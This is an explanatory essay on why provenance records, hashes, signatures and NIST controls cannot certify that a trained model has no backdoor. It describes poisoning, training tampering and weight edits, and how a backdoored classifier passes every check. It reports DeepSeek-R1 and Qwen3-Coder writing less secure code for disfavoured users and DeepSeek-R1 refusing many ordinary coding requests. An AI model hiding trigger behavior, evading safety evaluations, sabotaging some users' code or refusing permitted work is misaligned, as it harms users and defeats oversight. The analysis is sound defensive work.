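# Why provenance and integrity controls cannot certify that a trained model has no backdoor

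## Backdoors in trained models and the argument in outline

A backdoor in an AI model is behavior that someone deliberately put there and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. On other inputs the model works as its owner expects. *BadNets* (2017), an early demonstration, included a classifier for US street signs that classified stop signs as speed limit signs when they carried a special sticker. In 2019 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced TrojAI, a program to find such behavior in finished models. The name comes from "trojan", another word for a backdoor.

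Governments and armed forces approve software before it runs on their systems, based partly on evidence about its past. Provenance is the record of where a model, its data and its code came from and who handled them. An integrity control shows whether a file differs from its approved version. Whether such evidence can also certify that a trained model has no backdoor depends on what a trained model is.

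### What a trained model is

Most current AI models are neural networks. A network takes its input as a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Its first layer multiplies these by other numbers, called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple rule, such as setting negative results to zero, and passes the results to another layer of the same kind. The last layer produces a score for each possible answer. Programmers write the fairly short code for this arithmetic, but they do not write the weights. Models built by the TrojAI testers had up to 9 billion weights, according to the program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026).

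Training sets the weights. They start out random. The training program runs an example through the network, compares the output with the desired answer, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. Then it does the same with more examples, often millions of them. The result depends on the data, on the code that runs the training, and on the random numbers that fix the starting weights and usually the order of the examples:

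weights = Train(data, code, random numbers)

Reese and colleagues trained many of their test models from scratch because a different random seed gave each one significantly different weights, even when the task was the same. A model trained this way has no single correct set of weights to compare it with.

A reviewer who distrusts an ordinary program can read its source code and look for a line that lets in anyone who types a certain password. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a model backdoor as a conditional instruction too, but one that the model has learned: if this phrase appears, do that. No line of the model's code contains this instruction. It exists only in the combined effect of the model's numerical weights, many of which may also contribute to its ordinary behavior, so a scanner that looks for malicious code cannot find it.

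A weight's position in the file doesn't reveal what it does, because the units inside a layer can be reordered, along with their connections, without changing what the network computes. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out from the weights what steps a network carries out. They have had partial success, but nobody can yet go through the weights of a large model and list everything it would do. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) surveys what the field has yet to solve.

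### The patch and the soldier

IARPA's public program page, *TrojAI*, gives the example of a classifier that sorts people in photographs into possible soldiers and civilians by whether they wear fatigues. An adversary has trained it to treat anyone with a certain military patch, the trigger, as a civilian. The patch suits the adversary, who can keep it out of sight until the day it is needed and then issue it to troops. IARPA notes that a trigger has to be rare in normal operation, since a common one would spoil the model's everyday performance and make its users suspicious.

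Researchers describe a backdoored model with two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wants. If the classifier labels 98 of 100 soldiers wearing the patch as civilians, the rate is 98%. Accuracy on clean inputs is the share of inputs without the trigger that the model gets right. An attacker wants both numbers to be high and can often achieve this. The backdoored networks in *BadNets*, for example, matched the state of the art on the user's training and validation samples.

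An ordinary acceptance test mostly measures accuracy on clean inputs. Suppose the patch appears in one photograph out of 100,000, and the army tests the classifier on 10,000 photographs drawn at random. There is about a 90% chance that no photograph in the test shows the patch. If one does, the backdoor adds at most one error in 10,000, and that error looks like any other mistake.

People looking for backdoors can also confuse them with plain mistakes. Reese and colleagues report that a network that keeps misreading one category may have a backdoor or may just be badly trained, and that false alarms of this sort were a problem throughout TrojAI. Ordinary training can also produce natural trojans, which are flaws that act like backdoors but involve no attacker. And an adversary who never touched the training can sometimes fool a finished model with a specially designed input. Johns Hopkins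 APL, the applied physics laboratory that helped test TrojAI's detectors, distinguishes such "test-time attacks" from backdoors, which get into a model during its development or, as more recent work shows, afterwards.

### Three ways in

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning partly by the stage of a model's life in which they occur. The relevant stages for backdoors are data collection, training, and the storage and delivery of the finished weights.

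**Poisoned data.** An attacker adds or changes training examples so that the model learns an association the attacker chose. Majurski, Juba and colleagues illustrate this in *Trojan Detection Evaluation* with a few extra pictures of stop signs, each with a yellow square and labeled "speed limit sign". For the soldier classifier, the attacker would add photographs of soldiers wearing the patch, labeled as civilians. The training code then runs exactly as intended. Specially crafted examples with correct labels can also produce a backdoor, according to the TrojAI documentation. Reese and colleagues call data poisoning the most common method in the research literature. Outsiders can use it because even developers who train their own models typically use some data from elsewhere, as Johns Hopkins APL points out.

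**An attacker can tamper with the training procedure itself.** *BadNets* was motivated by the risk that a customer who pays someone else to train a network gets back a backdoored one that passes the customer's tests. The TrojAI testers made models of this kind for their detection contests by altering the reward that game-playing agents received during training. The trained agents crossed a grid to their goal as usual but steered into lava when the trigger was in view. Insiders can also have the access needed to tamper with training. Reese and colleagues cite press reports that an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, sabotaged model training by manipulating code. Details are scarce, and they conclude only that a junior insider could be a substantial threat.

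**Edited weights.** Someone with write access to the finished model file can change the model's weights directly. Microsoft researchers showed in November 2026 that edits to fewer than ten neurons, the small units that make up a network, could make an AI agent run an attacker's command when a trigger appeared. The edits required no retraining, and the agent behaved normally in standard safety evaluations (Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*). An attacker could get write access through a compromised account or storage system, so models that an organization built itself are also exposed.

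Reese and colleagues also list a malicious component in the network's architecture (the layout of its layers and operations). They set this possibility aside because a buyer can compare the architecture with published designs, and any difference would need an explanation. Buyers have no such comparison for the weights of a model that its developer trained from scratch.

### The argument

To certify the absence of backdoors is to give evidence that rules out any backdoor, to a stated level of confidence, even against an attacker who knows the checks. This is a demanding standard, but it is the one that matters when the attacker may be a foreign intelligence service with time to study the approval process. The argument that provenance and integrity evidence falls short of it has four premises:

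1. Provenance and integrity evidence concerns a model's origin, the process that produced it, and whether its files are still the same.
2. A backdoor can enter through a process that the records describe correctly.
3. Inspecting the finished model cannot in general rule out a backdoor.
4. Nobody can rely on later training to remove one.

Therefore, provenance and integrity evidence does not certify that a trained model has no backdoor.

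The soldier classifier shows how the first two premises work together. Suppose its developer licensed photos from a supplier, and somebody had added photos of soldiers wearing the patch, mislabeled as civilians. The developer accurately records the supplier, the dataset, the code and the training run. It signs the finished file, and the army confirms on delivery that the file is the one the developer signed. The classifier still mistakes a soldier wearing the patch for a civilian. A clean classifier from the same developer would have come with paperwork of the same kind and quality, so the army cannot tell from the paperwork which of the two it has.

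One objection is that the bad photographs are in the recorded dataset, where anyone could find them. Searching may be practical for a few thousand photographs, but IARPA considers the vast public datasets behind much of modern AI impractical to secure or monitor, and Reese and colleagues think the amount of data all but guarantees that a developer cannot validate every sample. Anyone who did look would also have to recognize a poisoned example on sight, which is harder when its label is correct. If records became complete enough, and checks on the recorded material good enough, a truthful record might expose the backdoor, and the second premise could then fail.

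An approving official could accept all this and still hope to deal with a possible backdoor by other means. The army might scan the classifier when it arrives, or train it further on photographs it trusts in the hope of removing any backdoor. The premises about inspection and later training address these two proposals, and those premises are more open to dispute than the first two.

Some experts are optimistic about detecting backdoors by inspecting the model itself. In IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024), Kristopher Reese, TrojAI's program manager, acknowledged that detection can be difficult, especially in larger models, but said the program was "making great strides in proving that this is not an unsolvable problem". TrojAI's final report, with Reese as first author, is more guarded. It says that a detector can always miss a backdoor and that large language models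 remain an unsolved challenge. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) announced that frontier AI agents can identify anomalous edits to a model's weights. But Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a Microsoft researcher, said that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe", in a statement that Pogorelec quotes.

That remark does not settle the premise, because certification requires a stated level of confidence, which a scan could provide without proving beyond any doubt that a model has no backdoor. A method that finds backdoors at a known rate, even when their makers designed them with that method in mind, would refute the premise. A detector that does well on one family of backdoors is useful evidence about that family.

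The premise about later training is easier to support because it is weaker. It is only that an official cannot count on further training to remove a backdoor, even if it sometimes does, perhaps often. In *BadNets*, the trigger still cut accuracy by 25% on average after the street sign network was retrained for another task. Reese and colleagues looked back on years of attempts at repair and found no guarantee that treatment removes all of the unwanted behavior. It may only make the behavior rarer or milder.

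### What the conclusion does not say

Provenance and integrity controls are still useful. Suppose an official puts the chance of a backdoor at 1 in 100 before seeing any evidence, with half of that risk from edits to the file after release and half from poisoned data (the figures are invented). Sound proof that the file is exactly the one the developer released eliminates the risk from later edits, so the chance of a backdoor falls to about 1 in 200. That is a large reduction for a check that takes little effort. The remaining risk comes from poisoned data, and checking the same file again, however carefully, will not reduce it.

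Provenance also improves some inspections. Papailiopoulos holds that reliable detection of edited weights requires a comparison with the originals, so a defender needs to know which file is the original. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft therefore advises customers to compare each version of a model with its declared base model before deployment and after every update. This comparison can expose later edits but not a backdoor that was already in the base model. Reese and colleagues also recommend provenance checks, combined with careful data sourcing, filters on a running model and continuous monitoring, because they say no single safeguard is enough.

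The conclusion also does not imply that many models have backdoors. Reese and colleagues tried TrojAI's detection methods on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. Most of the publicly known cases were academic demonstrations or fairly crude attempts. When people did find harmful models in a repository, the harm came from malicious code that ran on the user's computer, not from a hidden trigger. Microsoft has not seen attackers use the weight edits that its researchers demonstrated. This is decent evidence that planted backdoors are uncommon for now, but it is weaker evidence about careful attackers, whose backdoors would be the most likely to escape detection.

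## What hashes, signatures and provenance records prove

An army that buys the soldier classifier can ask its developer for a hash of the weights, a digital signature, a list of the training data, a signed record of the training run, and a log of everyone who has held the file since. Each of these supports a definite claim, sometimes with near certainty. According to the first premise of the argument, these claims concern only the file's history, not what the classifier will do with a photograph. Testing that premise requires stating each claim exactly.

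### A hash of the weights

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string called a digest. SHA-256, a common US standard, produces a digest of 256 bits whether the file holds one paragraph or 9 billion weights. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different digest, and there is no publicly known practical way to find two files that share one. The army's check is

hash(delivered file) = hash(approved file)

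and a match means, for practical purposes, that the two files are identical bit for bit.

If a model file's hash matches the approved digest, the file has not changed since someone recorded that digest. Microsoft's researchers demonstrated weight edits to fewer than ten neurons, and a file edited this way would fail the check just as surely as a completely different file. The army needs to get the approved digest by a route that the attacker cannot tamper with, and to repeat the check, because a match on delivery does not rule out later edits.

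A matching digest does not rule out anything that was already in the approved file, so a file that had a backdoor when the developer recorded its digest passes the check. Digests also have little to do with behavior. Reordering the units in a layer does not affect what the network computes, but it changes the file's digest, so the reordered file fails.

### A signature on the weights

An attacker who can replace a file on the developer's website can probably replace the digest published next to it. Digital signatures address this weakness. The developer signs the digest with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. As long as the signature scheme is sound, a valid signature shows that somebody with access to the private key signed exactly this file. This rules out impostors without the key and changes made after signing. It does not rule out a stolen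 key, a dishonest signer, or an honest signer who does not know what the model has learned.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, maintains a tool for signing models, which often consist of many files. The tool hashes each file and signs the list of hashes, so a user can detect an altered or missing file. It never runs the model or analyzes its weights. A valid signature therefore gives the user no evidence about whether the model contains a backdoor that the signer did not know about.

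An honest developer's signature on a model means that the developer intends to release that file, but does not mean that they intend everything the model will do. This distinction matters more for models than for programs, because programmers can read the source code they sign.

Ordinary software can have the same problem. In an attack revealed in 2020, intruders inserted a backdoor into a product of the software company SolarWinds while the company was building it. SolarWinds then sent its customers the resulting updates with its own valid signatures.

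### Records of data, training and custody

A dataset manifest lists the files in a training set, ideally with the source and digest of each. It is evidence that the dataset consisted of exactly these files. If someone later swaps a photograph, its digest will no longer match the manifest, and if a problem is found, investigators can examine the same photographs. The manifest does not show whether the photographs were sound when the developer listed them. A picture of a soldier wearing the patch, labeled "civilian", gets a line in the manifest and a correct digest like any other picture. A manifest alone also does not connect the dataset to a model, since a developer could list one dataset and train on another.

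A signed training record links a model's weights to the run that produced them. It is a form of attestation, a signed statement that a named step took place as described. In this case, the signer states that a specific system ran specific code on specific data and produced a file with a specific digest. If the signing system is secure and reports the run accurately, the record rules out weights from an undisclosed run. It does not rule out harmful data or code in the declared run, because the record can list both accurately.

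SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification, is a leading framework for provenance records of ordinary software. Version 1.2 defines levels with increasing security guarantees and recommends a format for provenance attestations. It defines integrity as "protection against tampering or unauthorized modification" and requires source code to represent "the intent of the producer". Source code with a backdoor that the producer wants meets that requirement. The framework's list of threats includes a producer who intentionally creates a malicious version to harm customers, but according to the specification, this kind of attack has no direct remedy.

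SLSA tries to counter a rogue employee who makes a change the company never approved. The customer checks that the version it received "was created in the expected manner", which might include approval by a second person. This can work well for source code, since the second person can read the change. For the soldier classifier, that person would have to notice a few mislabeled photographs in a large dataset. If nobody notices them, the model was still created in the expected manner.

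A custody log records who held a file, where and when. If the log is complete, it shows that only the listed people and systems could have changed the file during the period it covers. It does not rule out abuse by anyone listed or tampering before the first entry. If the file's digests from the start and end of the period match, the file is unchanged, and the log adds little to that evidence. Custody logs are more useful for material that keeps changing, such as a growing dataset or partly trained weights, because there is no fixed digest to compare.

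### What the federal controls require

US federal agencies select their safeguards from NIST's catalog, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53). An official approving a model would probably cite five of its controls. The table quotes NIST's requirement for each and lists the evidence a model's developer could offer.

| Control | Requirement | Evidence for a model |
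|---|---|---|
| SI-7, integrity | "integrity verification tools to detect unauthorized changes" | Hash of the weights |
| CM-14, signed components | No installation unless the component is "digitally signed using a certificate that is recognized and approved by the organization" | Signature on the weights |
| SR-4, provenance | "Document, monitor, and maintain valid provenance" | Manifest, training record, custody log |
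| SR-11, authenticity | Means to "detect and prevent counterfeit components from entering the system" | Signature, purchase records |
| SI-3, malicious code | Mechanisms "to detect and eradicate malicious code" | Malware scan of the model's files |

NIST (2025) updated the catalog in August 2025, mainly to make software patches more reliable, but the changes it listed did not alter the basic text of these five controls. Not every system needs all five. Agencies rate their systems as low, moderate or high impact, according to the harm a breach could do. The Department of Education (2025), for example, applies SI-3 at all three levels but SI-7 only at moderate and high.

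SI-7 addresses unauthorized changes, so it does not cover a change that the developer approved. CM-14 covers software and firmware, and applies to a file of weights only if an agency decides that the file counts as software. SR-11 targets counterfeits, so a genuine product of the named developer meets it whether or not the product is harmful.

One of SR-4's enhancements (optional additions to a control) calls for validating a product's "internal composition". For software, NIST explains, this means which open-source and proprietary code the product contains, and in which versions. The equivalent for a model would be a list of ingredients, such as its base model, datasets and training code. Such a list is useful, but two models with the same list can differ in whether one dataset contained a few hundred bad labels. Elsewhere in the catalog, NIST sets out the conservative assumption that a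 compound component is only as trustworthy as its least trustworthy part. If training data counts as a part, signing the finished model does not make it more trustworthy than its least trustworthy data source.

SI-3 is the only one of the five whose official explanation mentions backdoors. NIST lists them, with logic bombs, as examples of malicious code that commercial or custom software could contain. It also says that scanners may be unable to detect some malicious code, so a clean malware scan does not rule out backdoors, though an official might take it as evidence against them in general. For code that scanners cannot detect, NIST tells organizations to rely on secure coding, configuration management, trusted procurement and monitoring, so that software "does not perform functions other than the functions intended".

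That goal is also right for a model, but these fallbacks give an official little help in reaching it. Secure coding applies to the code around the weights. Configuration management covers changes, and trusted procurement covers suppliers. Monitoring does examine the model's behavior, but if the trigger is rare, the backdoor may not show until the adversary uses it.

Under an enhancement of SR-5 in NIST's catalog, agencies also assess a product before accepting it. NIST lists backdoors among the things to look for, and the methods range from analyzing the product's code to penetration testing. NIST therefore does not treat hashes and signatures as a substitute for examining the product. An agency can cite this control for a model too, but the assurance it provides then depends on how well anyone can examine the model's weights.

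### NIST's overlays for AI

NIST is developing overlays for applying the catalog to AI. An overlay is a set of controls selected from the catalog and adapted to one kind of system or use. NIST released the concept paper in August 2025, and Waters (2025), in *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems*, reported that the overlays would address vulnerabilities unique to AI. The project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, lists five planned use cases: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. The project's name referred to "Securing AI Systems" until October 2026, when NIST changed it after an executive order directed agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence".

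The most detailed text so far is an annotated outline that NIST (2026) prepared for a workshop in January. It covers predictive AI, which would include the soldier classifier, although its examples are forecasting equipment failures and screening job applicants. NIST planned to issue a full draft by the end of June 2026 and final versions in 2027. As of October 20, 2026, the project's page listed nothing newer than the outline.

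The outline makes no claim about backdoors. It proposes to include SI-3, SI-7, SR-4 and SR-11, but does not yet explain how to adapt them to a model. CM-14 is not on the list, which NIST describes as incomplete. The most relevant passage in the sample text, on monitoring, says that automated methods identify attempts to subvert a model, including by poisoning, but it names no method and gives no error rate. Another passage suggests using measures of trust in the training data as benchmarks for resilience against "known attack types". Such benchmarks would be useful, but certification must also hold against an attacker who knows them and designs a new attack to evade them.

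Later NIST documents could go further. NIST (2025) says it could map the catalog's controls to the specific files and practices used to develop AI, if resources allow. The outline ties its controls to the attacks in NIST's 2025 taxonomy, and a draft of the next edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2026), is open for comment until December 18, 2026. The finished overlays will still be optional, since NIST tells organizations to use as many or as few of the suggestions as they like.

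### A backdoored classifier that passes every check

Suppose the soldier classifier's developer works for the adversary. The developer trains the classifier to label anyone wearing the patch as a civilian, signs the finished file, and delivers it to the army with full and accurate records.

The army starts with SI-7. The digest of the delivered file matches the developer's, and still matches each time the system starts. This result is correct because nobody has changed the file since its release. For CM-14, the army confirms that the signature belongs to a certificate on its approved list. The file also meets SR-11 because it is not counterfeit.

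The army meets SR-4, which requires it to keep a valid record of the data. Its records correctly name the company, the training code, the machines, the dates and every photograph in the dataset. The manifest lists the mislabeled photographs with correct digests, and the custody log has no gaps. An auditor could use the manifest to look for bad labels, but SR-4 does not require anyone to do so.

For SI-3, the army scans the file for malware. This is worth doing because some model formats can also hold code that runs when a user opens the file. The scanner correctly finds no such code in the classifier's file, which contains only numbers and a description of their layout. An assessor would be wrong to fail the classifier on any of these five controls.

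In a second version of the story, the developer is honest and signs a clean classifier. An intruder then replaces it with a backdoored file, identical bit for bit to the one the dishonest developer signed in the first version. This time the digest does not match and the signature is invalid, so the army rejects the file, even though it responds to the patch exactly as the accepted one did. The result depends on who approved the file and whether it changed afterward, not on how the file behaves.

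This can also be put in terms of probability. Suppose the army believed before delivery that there was a 1 in 100 chance that this developer had planted a backdoor (an invented figure). The evidence changes the odds by a simple rule:

odds after = odds before × P(pass | developer planted a backdoor) ÷ P(pass | clean)

A clean classifier with proper paperwork almost always passes the checks, and so does one that the developer backdoored before signing. The ratio of the two probabilities is therefore about 1, so passing leaves the chance of such a backdoor at about 1 in 100. A classifier that an intruder swapped in would almost never pass, so the same checks practically eliminate that risk.

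The army can learn from a signature who made the model, which is a good reason to require signatures. If backdoors are far rarer in models from a vetted contractor than in models from an anonymous account, the army can consider a backdoor much less likely once it knows the file came from the contractor. But this reassurance comes from what the army knows about the contractor, and the signature only allows the army to apply that knowledge to this file. A foreign intelligence service that wanted to plant a backdoor would also have good reason to choose a contractor whose signature the army trusts.

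### Why ordinary software is easier to check

A dishonest software company could also pass these five checks with a backdoored program if the malware scanner missed the backdoor. But customers can do more further checks on ordinary software than on a trained model.

A software customer can ask to see the source code. NIST calls the ability to examine source code the major security advantage of open-source software. An enhancement of NIST's control CM-7 prohibits programs that come without source code, or from sources with little or no warranty, unless there is a compelling need and the authorizing official approves. A model has no source code that specifies its behavior. The closest equivalent is its training data and training code, but a reviewer who has read both still does not know what the model learned from them.

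Some software projects set up their builds so that anyone who compiles the same source code gets an identical file. An outsider can then confirm that the program customers run came from the code that reviewers read. Repeating a training run is harder, and an exact match would only show that the weights came from a particular dataset. A dataset does not specify a model's behavior the way source code specifies a program's.

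Without the source code, a scanner can still compare a finished program's instructions with known malware, or run the program in isolation and watch for suspicious actions, such as an attempt to contact an unknown server. A scanner has no comparable signs to look for in the soldier classifier, because a clean version and a backdoored one with the same architecture carry out the same multiplications and additions in the same order, only with different numbers. When the backdoor is active, the classifier outputs "civilian", as it does many times on an ordinary day.

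Reviewers and scanners miss backdoors in programs too, so the difference is one of degree. Thousands of SolarWinds customers installed the tampered updates before anyone noticed. But once the security company FireEye became suspicious, its analysts could take the program apart, find the added instructions and describe what they did. Analysts who suspected the soldier classifier just as strongly would have a file of numbers and no established way to find the rule about the patch in it.

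A signature is therefore more useful on a program that competent people have reviewed. If they found no backdoor, a matching hash extends that finding to every copy, along with the chance that they missed something. For the soldier classifier, the main finding to extend is a test result. If the developer measured 95% accuracy on clean photographs, a matching hash is evidence that the army's copy has the same weights, so it should score the same on those photographs and respond to the patch exactly as the developer's copy does.

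## What it would mean for a model to have no backdoor

The claim that the soldier classifier has no backdoor could be about its history, meaning that no supplier, employee or intruder planted one in the data, the training code or the weights. It could also be about its behavior, meaning that no patch, badge or other feature an adversary could add to a photograph will reliably make the classifier call a soldier a civilian. The army's safety depends on the claim about behavior.

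Either claim can be true while the other is false. An attacker can plant a trigger that hardly works. In one TrojAI contest on question answering, the testers used a backdoored model only if it scored above 0.75, on a scale from 0 to 1, for giving the attacker's answer when the trigger was present. Reese and colleagues later examined models that had missed this mark, and most scored between 0.1 and 0.4. Each had a planted backdoor, but an attacker could not have relied on it. A model can also learn an exploitable flaw from data that nobody tampered with.

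Proving either claim would rule out a working backdoor in the strict sense, meaning one that somebody planted. Provenance evidence bears directly only on the history claim, and it does not fully prove that claim because an accurate record can list poisoned photographs. Even if it did, the army would still not know whether some innocent feature of a photograph has the same effect as the patch.

The behavior claim needs a more exact statement. No useful classifier satisfies the literal version, that no input ever produces the output an attacker wants, because a soldier could hold a large photograph of a civilian in front of the camera. A usable version names a set of triggers T and a highest tolerable success rate s:

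for every trigger t in T: P(answer is "civilian" | photograph of a soldier with t added) ≤ s

Choosing T is the hardest part. Every classifier fails if T includes patches that cover the whole soldier, but if T includes only patches the army has thought of, an attacker can use something else.

### Natural trojans and other lookalikes

Three other kinds of failure can resemble a backdoor.

| Failure | Origin | Example |
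|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | Somebody planted it in the model | Soldiers wearing the patch pass as civilians |
| Natural trojan | Ordinary training on untampered data | Soldiers near a playground pass as civilians, because the training photographs showed only civilians there |
| Adversarial example | Somebody designed an input to fool the finished model | A soldier carries a printed pattern, computed from the weights, and passes as a civilian |
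| Ordinary error | Limits of the data or the training | The classifier misreads a blurred photograph taken at dusk |

Reese and colleagues give an example of a natural trojan in a model that sorts aerial images by type of facility. Schools often have soccer fields and military bases seldom do, so the model learns to associate the fields with schools. It may mistake a base with a soccer field for a school. An adversary who noticed this could build a soccer field on a base to hide it, without tampering with the model.

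Such flaws may be widespread. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) argues that most kinds of planted backdoor have natural counterparts in models trained in the standard way on clean data. In one such model, a version of the image classifier VGG16, the researchers found a small patch that worked as a trigger and looked much like a planted one. They suggest that backdoors may be inherent in normally trained models, as vulnerabilities are in ordinary software. If so, an attacker might only need to find a backdoor that the model already has.

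Backdoors are also hard to distinguish from adversarial examples by behavior alone. If a patch makes a model fail badly, an attacker may have trained the model to respond to it, or someone may have computed the patch after training. Researchers have also used adversarial patterns as planted triggers. To keep the two categories separate in its contests, the TrojAI team tried to build accurate models that resisted adversarial examples. This helped the contests, but an official who receives an unknown model cannot control how it was trained.

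### What TrojAI measured

A detector might flag a clean model that has a natural trojan. Johns Hopkins APL took each team's best detector from the first 12 TrojAI contests and looked for clean models that at least half of the teams had wrongly flagged. These made up 4% to 14% of the clean models in nine contests and 1% to 3% in the other three. Across all 12 contests, they were 126 of 1,730 clean models, or about 7%. An individual detector can have a much higher or lower false-positive rate, since this count includes only mistakes that many teams shared.

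The analysts then compared the flagged models with 10,000 random groups of clean models to see whether the flagged models had anything unusual in common. In the fifth contest, half of the 36 flagged models had been trained on the same set of Amazon grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets used. In several contests, the flagged models had also received unusually strong training against adversarial examples, a measure meant to make backdoors easier to tell apart. Neither pattern held in every contest. The analysts could not say whether these models contained natural trojans or the detectors performed poorly on unfamiliar datasets.

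A second experiment looked for natural trojans directly, in traffic-sign classifiers from the eleventh contest. For each model, a program adjusted the colors of a patch to cause as many consistent mistakes as possible. The testers tried three sizes of patch, placed on the sign or in a corner of the image, and repeated each search five times. The closest match to the planted triggers was a patch covering 5% to 15% of the sign.

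On backdoored models, the search often found the planted trigger. Among the small patches that worked more than 80% of the time on a type of sign the attacker had targeted, 73% produced the same wrong label as the planted trigger. Once the testers set aside patches that overlapped with planted triggers in this way, clean and backdoored models responded similarly. No remaining small patch on a sign worked more than 80% of the time, while planted triggers worked almost 100% of the time. The testers concluded that planted triggers were effectively a different class of attack and that natural trojans did not seem to be distorting the contest results.

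That conclusion is reasonable for these models but does not extend far. The eleventh contest had only one widely flagged clean model out of 108, so it provides little evidence about what caused false alarms in contests that had many. The gap in success rates also partly reflects the contest's design, because the testers had engineered triggers that almost always worked, and attackers may settle for less reliable ones. In a separate competition that Reese and colleagues describe, the organizers planted eight triggers that were everyday objects, such as a fork that made an image classifier answer "cicada". These worked between 18% and 43% of the time, well within the range that natural trojans can reach, so a threshold of 80% would miss all eight. Success rates also depend on the trigger's size. Large patches in the corner of the image fooled even clean models at high rates, because the models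 treated the patch as the main sign.

A third, exploratory study measured natural trojans as differences in error rates. For a feature of the image and a true class y, the quantity of interest is

P(error | feature present, class y) − P(error | feature absent, class y)

The testers divided this difference by its expected random variation, so that small samples would not produce large scores. They applied the method to a model they had fine-tuned on more than a million satellite images, sorted into about 60 types of facility. For military facilities, the error rate on images taken between 8:00 and 9:00 differed from the rate at other hours by 14 times the expected random variation. A difference this large is very unlikely to be chance, even though the testers had picked the most extreme of many time windows. Its cause is less certain, because the method treats the time of day as independent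 of other features, but images taken at that hour may differ in other ways, such as location.

The report defines natural trojans for language models but does not measure them, and it notes that very little research exists. The researchers instead studied three deliberately backdoored models to see how much weight the models gave to each word of a prompt, and found that trigger words received unusually high weight. This finding describes planted triggers, and the report offers it as a starting point for similar work on natural ones. The program therefore provides no estimate of how common natural trojans are in the models that agencies now most want to use.

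### A hard case: DeepSeek-R1

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight language model released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned topics that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive. The security company gave the model 50 coding tasks. For each task, it added 121 different combinations of irrelevant phrases, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan", to the model's standing instructions. It ran every version five times, for 30,250 requests in total. A second language model graded the code for security. On 85 responses that a person also graded, it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

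Without any added phrase, 19% of the code was vulnerable. The share rose to 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike also asked repeatedly for a website for a Uyghur group, and every version had severe flaws. In one, anyone could open the administrator's page without logging in. Websites for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

The model also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. Sometimes it wrote a detailed plan for the code before declining. CrowdStrike ran the raw model with no outside filter, so the refusals must come from the weights.

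CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggests that training for this purpose taught the model to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something negative, which then affected its code. This would be a case of emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of behavior causes bad behavior elsewhere. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, instead presented the findings as a sign that China's open models pose a growing threat of influence and cyber espionage.

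The size of the effect is uncertain. Each combination of phrases received 250 requests, so 27.2% corresponds to 68 vulnerable responses, against about 48 at the baseline rate. If the responses were independent, a gap that large would appear by chance once or twice in 121 comparisons. Lawfare, a national security publication, assumed that results CrowdStrike had not given were "not as bad". CrowdStrike does report statistically significant drops in security for mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet, which is better evidence than the single figure. The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries* reported a baseline of about 23% in earlier results, released in September 2025. The highest reported rate in those results was 42.1%, for the Islamic State, according to Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*. That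 fits a general association with condemned groups at least as well as a plan to sabotage China's critics.

One attempt at replication, described in gersonkroiz's LessWrong post *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, found no effect from the trigger phrases. But gersonkroiz cautioned that CrowdStrike had left out many details of its design and that the team had no security background. In one of the team's experiments, 85% of the code counted as vulnerable even without a trigger, and the same change in odds that CrowdStrike found would raise that only to about 90%. The failed replication is therefore a reason to doubt the effect, but not strong evidence against it.

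Later tests of other models had similar results. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) compares four Chinese models with an American one, Claude Opus 4.6. When the user appeared to work for a US federal agency, the vulnerability score of code from Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder rose by 130%. The scores of two other Chinese models rose by 20% and 5%, the fourth's did not change, and Claude's fell by 18%. Because of refusals, Booz Allen could score only 1,016 of 3,389 runs. The company, a defense contractor that has invested in testing such models, says it has no proof that the flaws are intentional but still recommends banning Chinese models from government use. Arghire's *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (2026) reports a smaller effect in another test of Qwen3-Coder, whose code was 19% more likely to be hackable when it was for a US defense contractor.

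A single striking comparison is weak evidence, as results for a model with no reported bias show. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) examines 16,117 pieces of code that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B wrote for users with different demographic descriptions. An automatic scanner found 48 security issues when the prompt had no description and between 34 and 71 when it had one. Reporting only the highest count would suggest a 48% increase, but the researchers found no systematic pattern.

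### Whether the weights can show intent

If the effect in DeepSeek-R1 is real, it is a backdoor only if someone intended it. Analyzing the weights cannot always show intent. Suppose one developer deliberately adds a thousand insecure programs for Tibetan customers to the training data, and another collects the same thousand programs from the internet without noticing the flaws. If both use the same remaining data, code and random numbers, they get identical weights, so no analysis of the weights could show which developer added the flaws on purpose.

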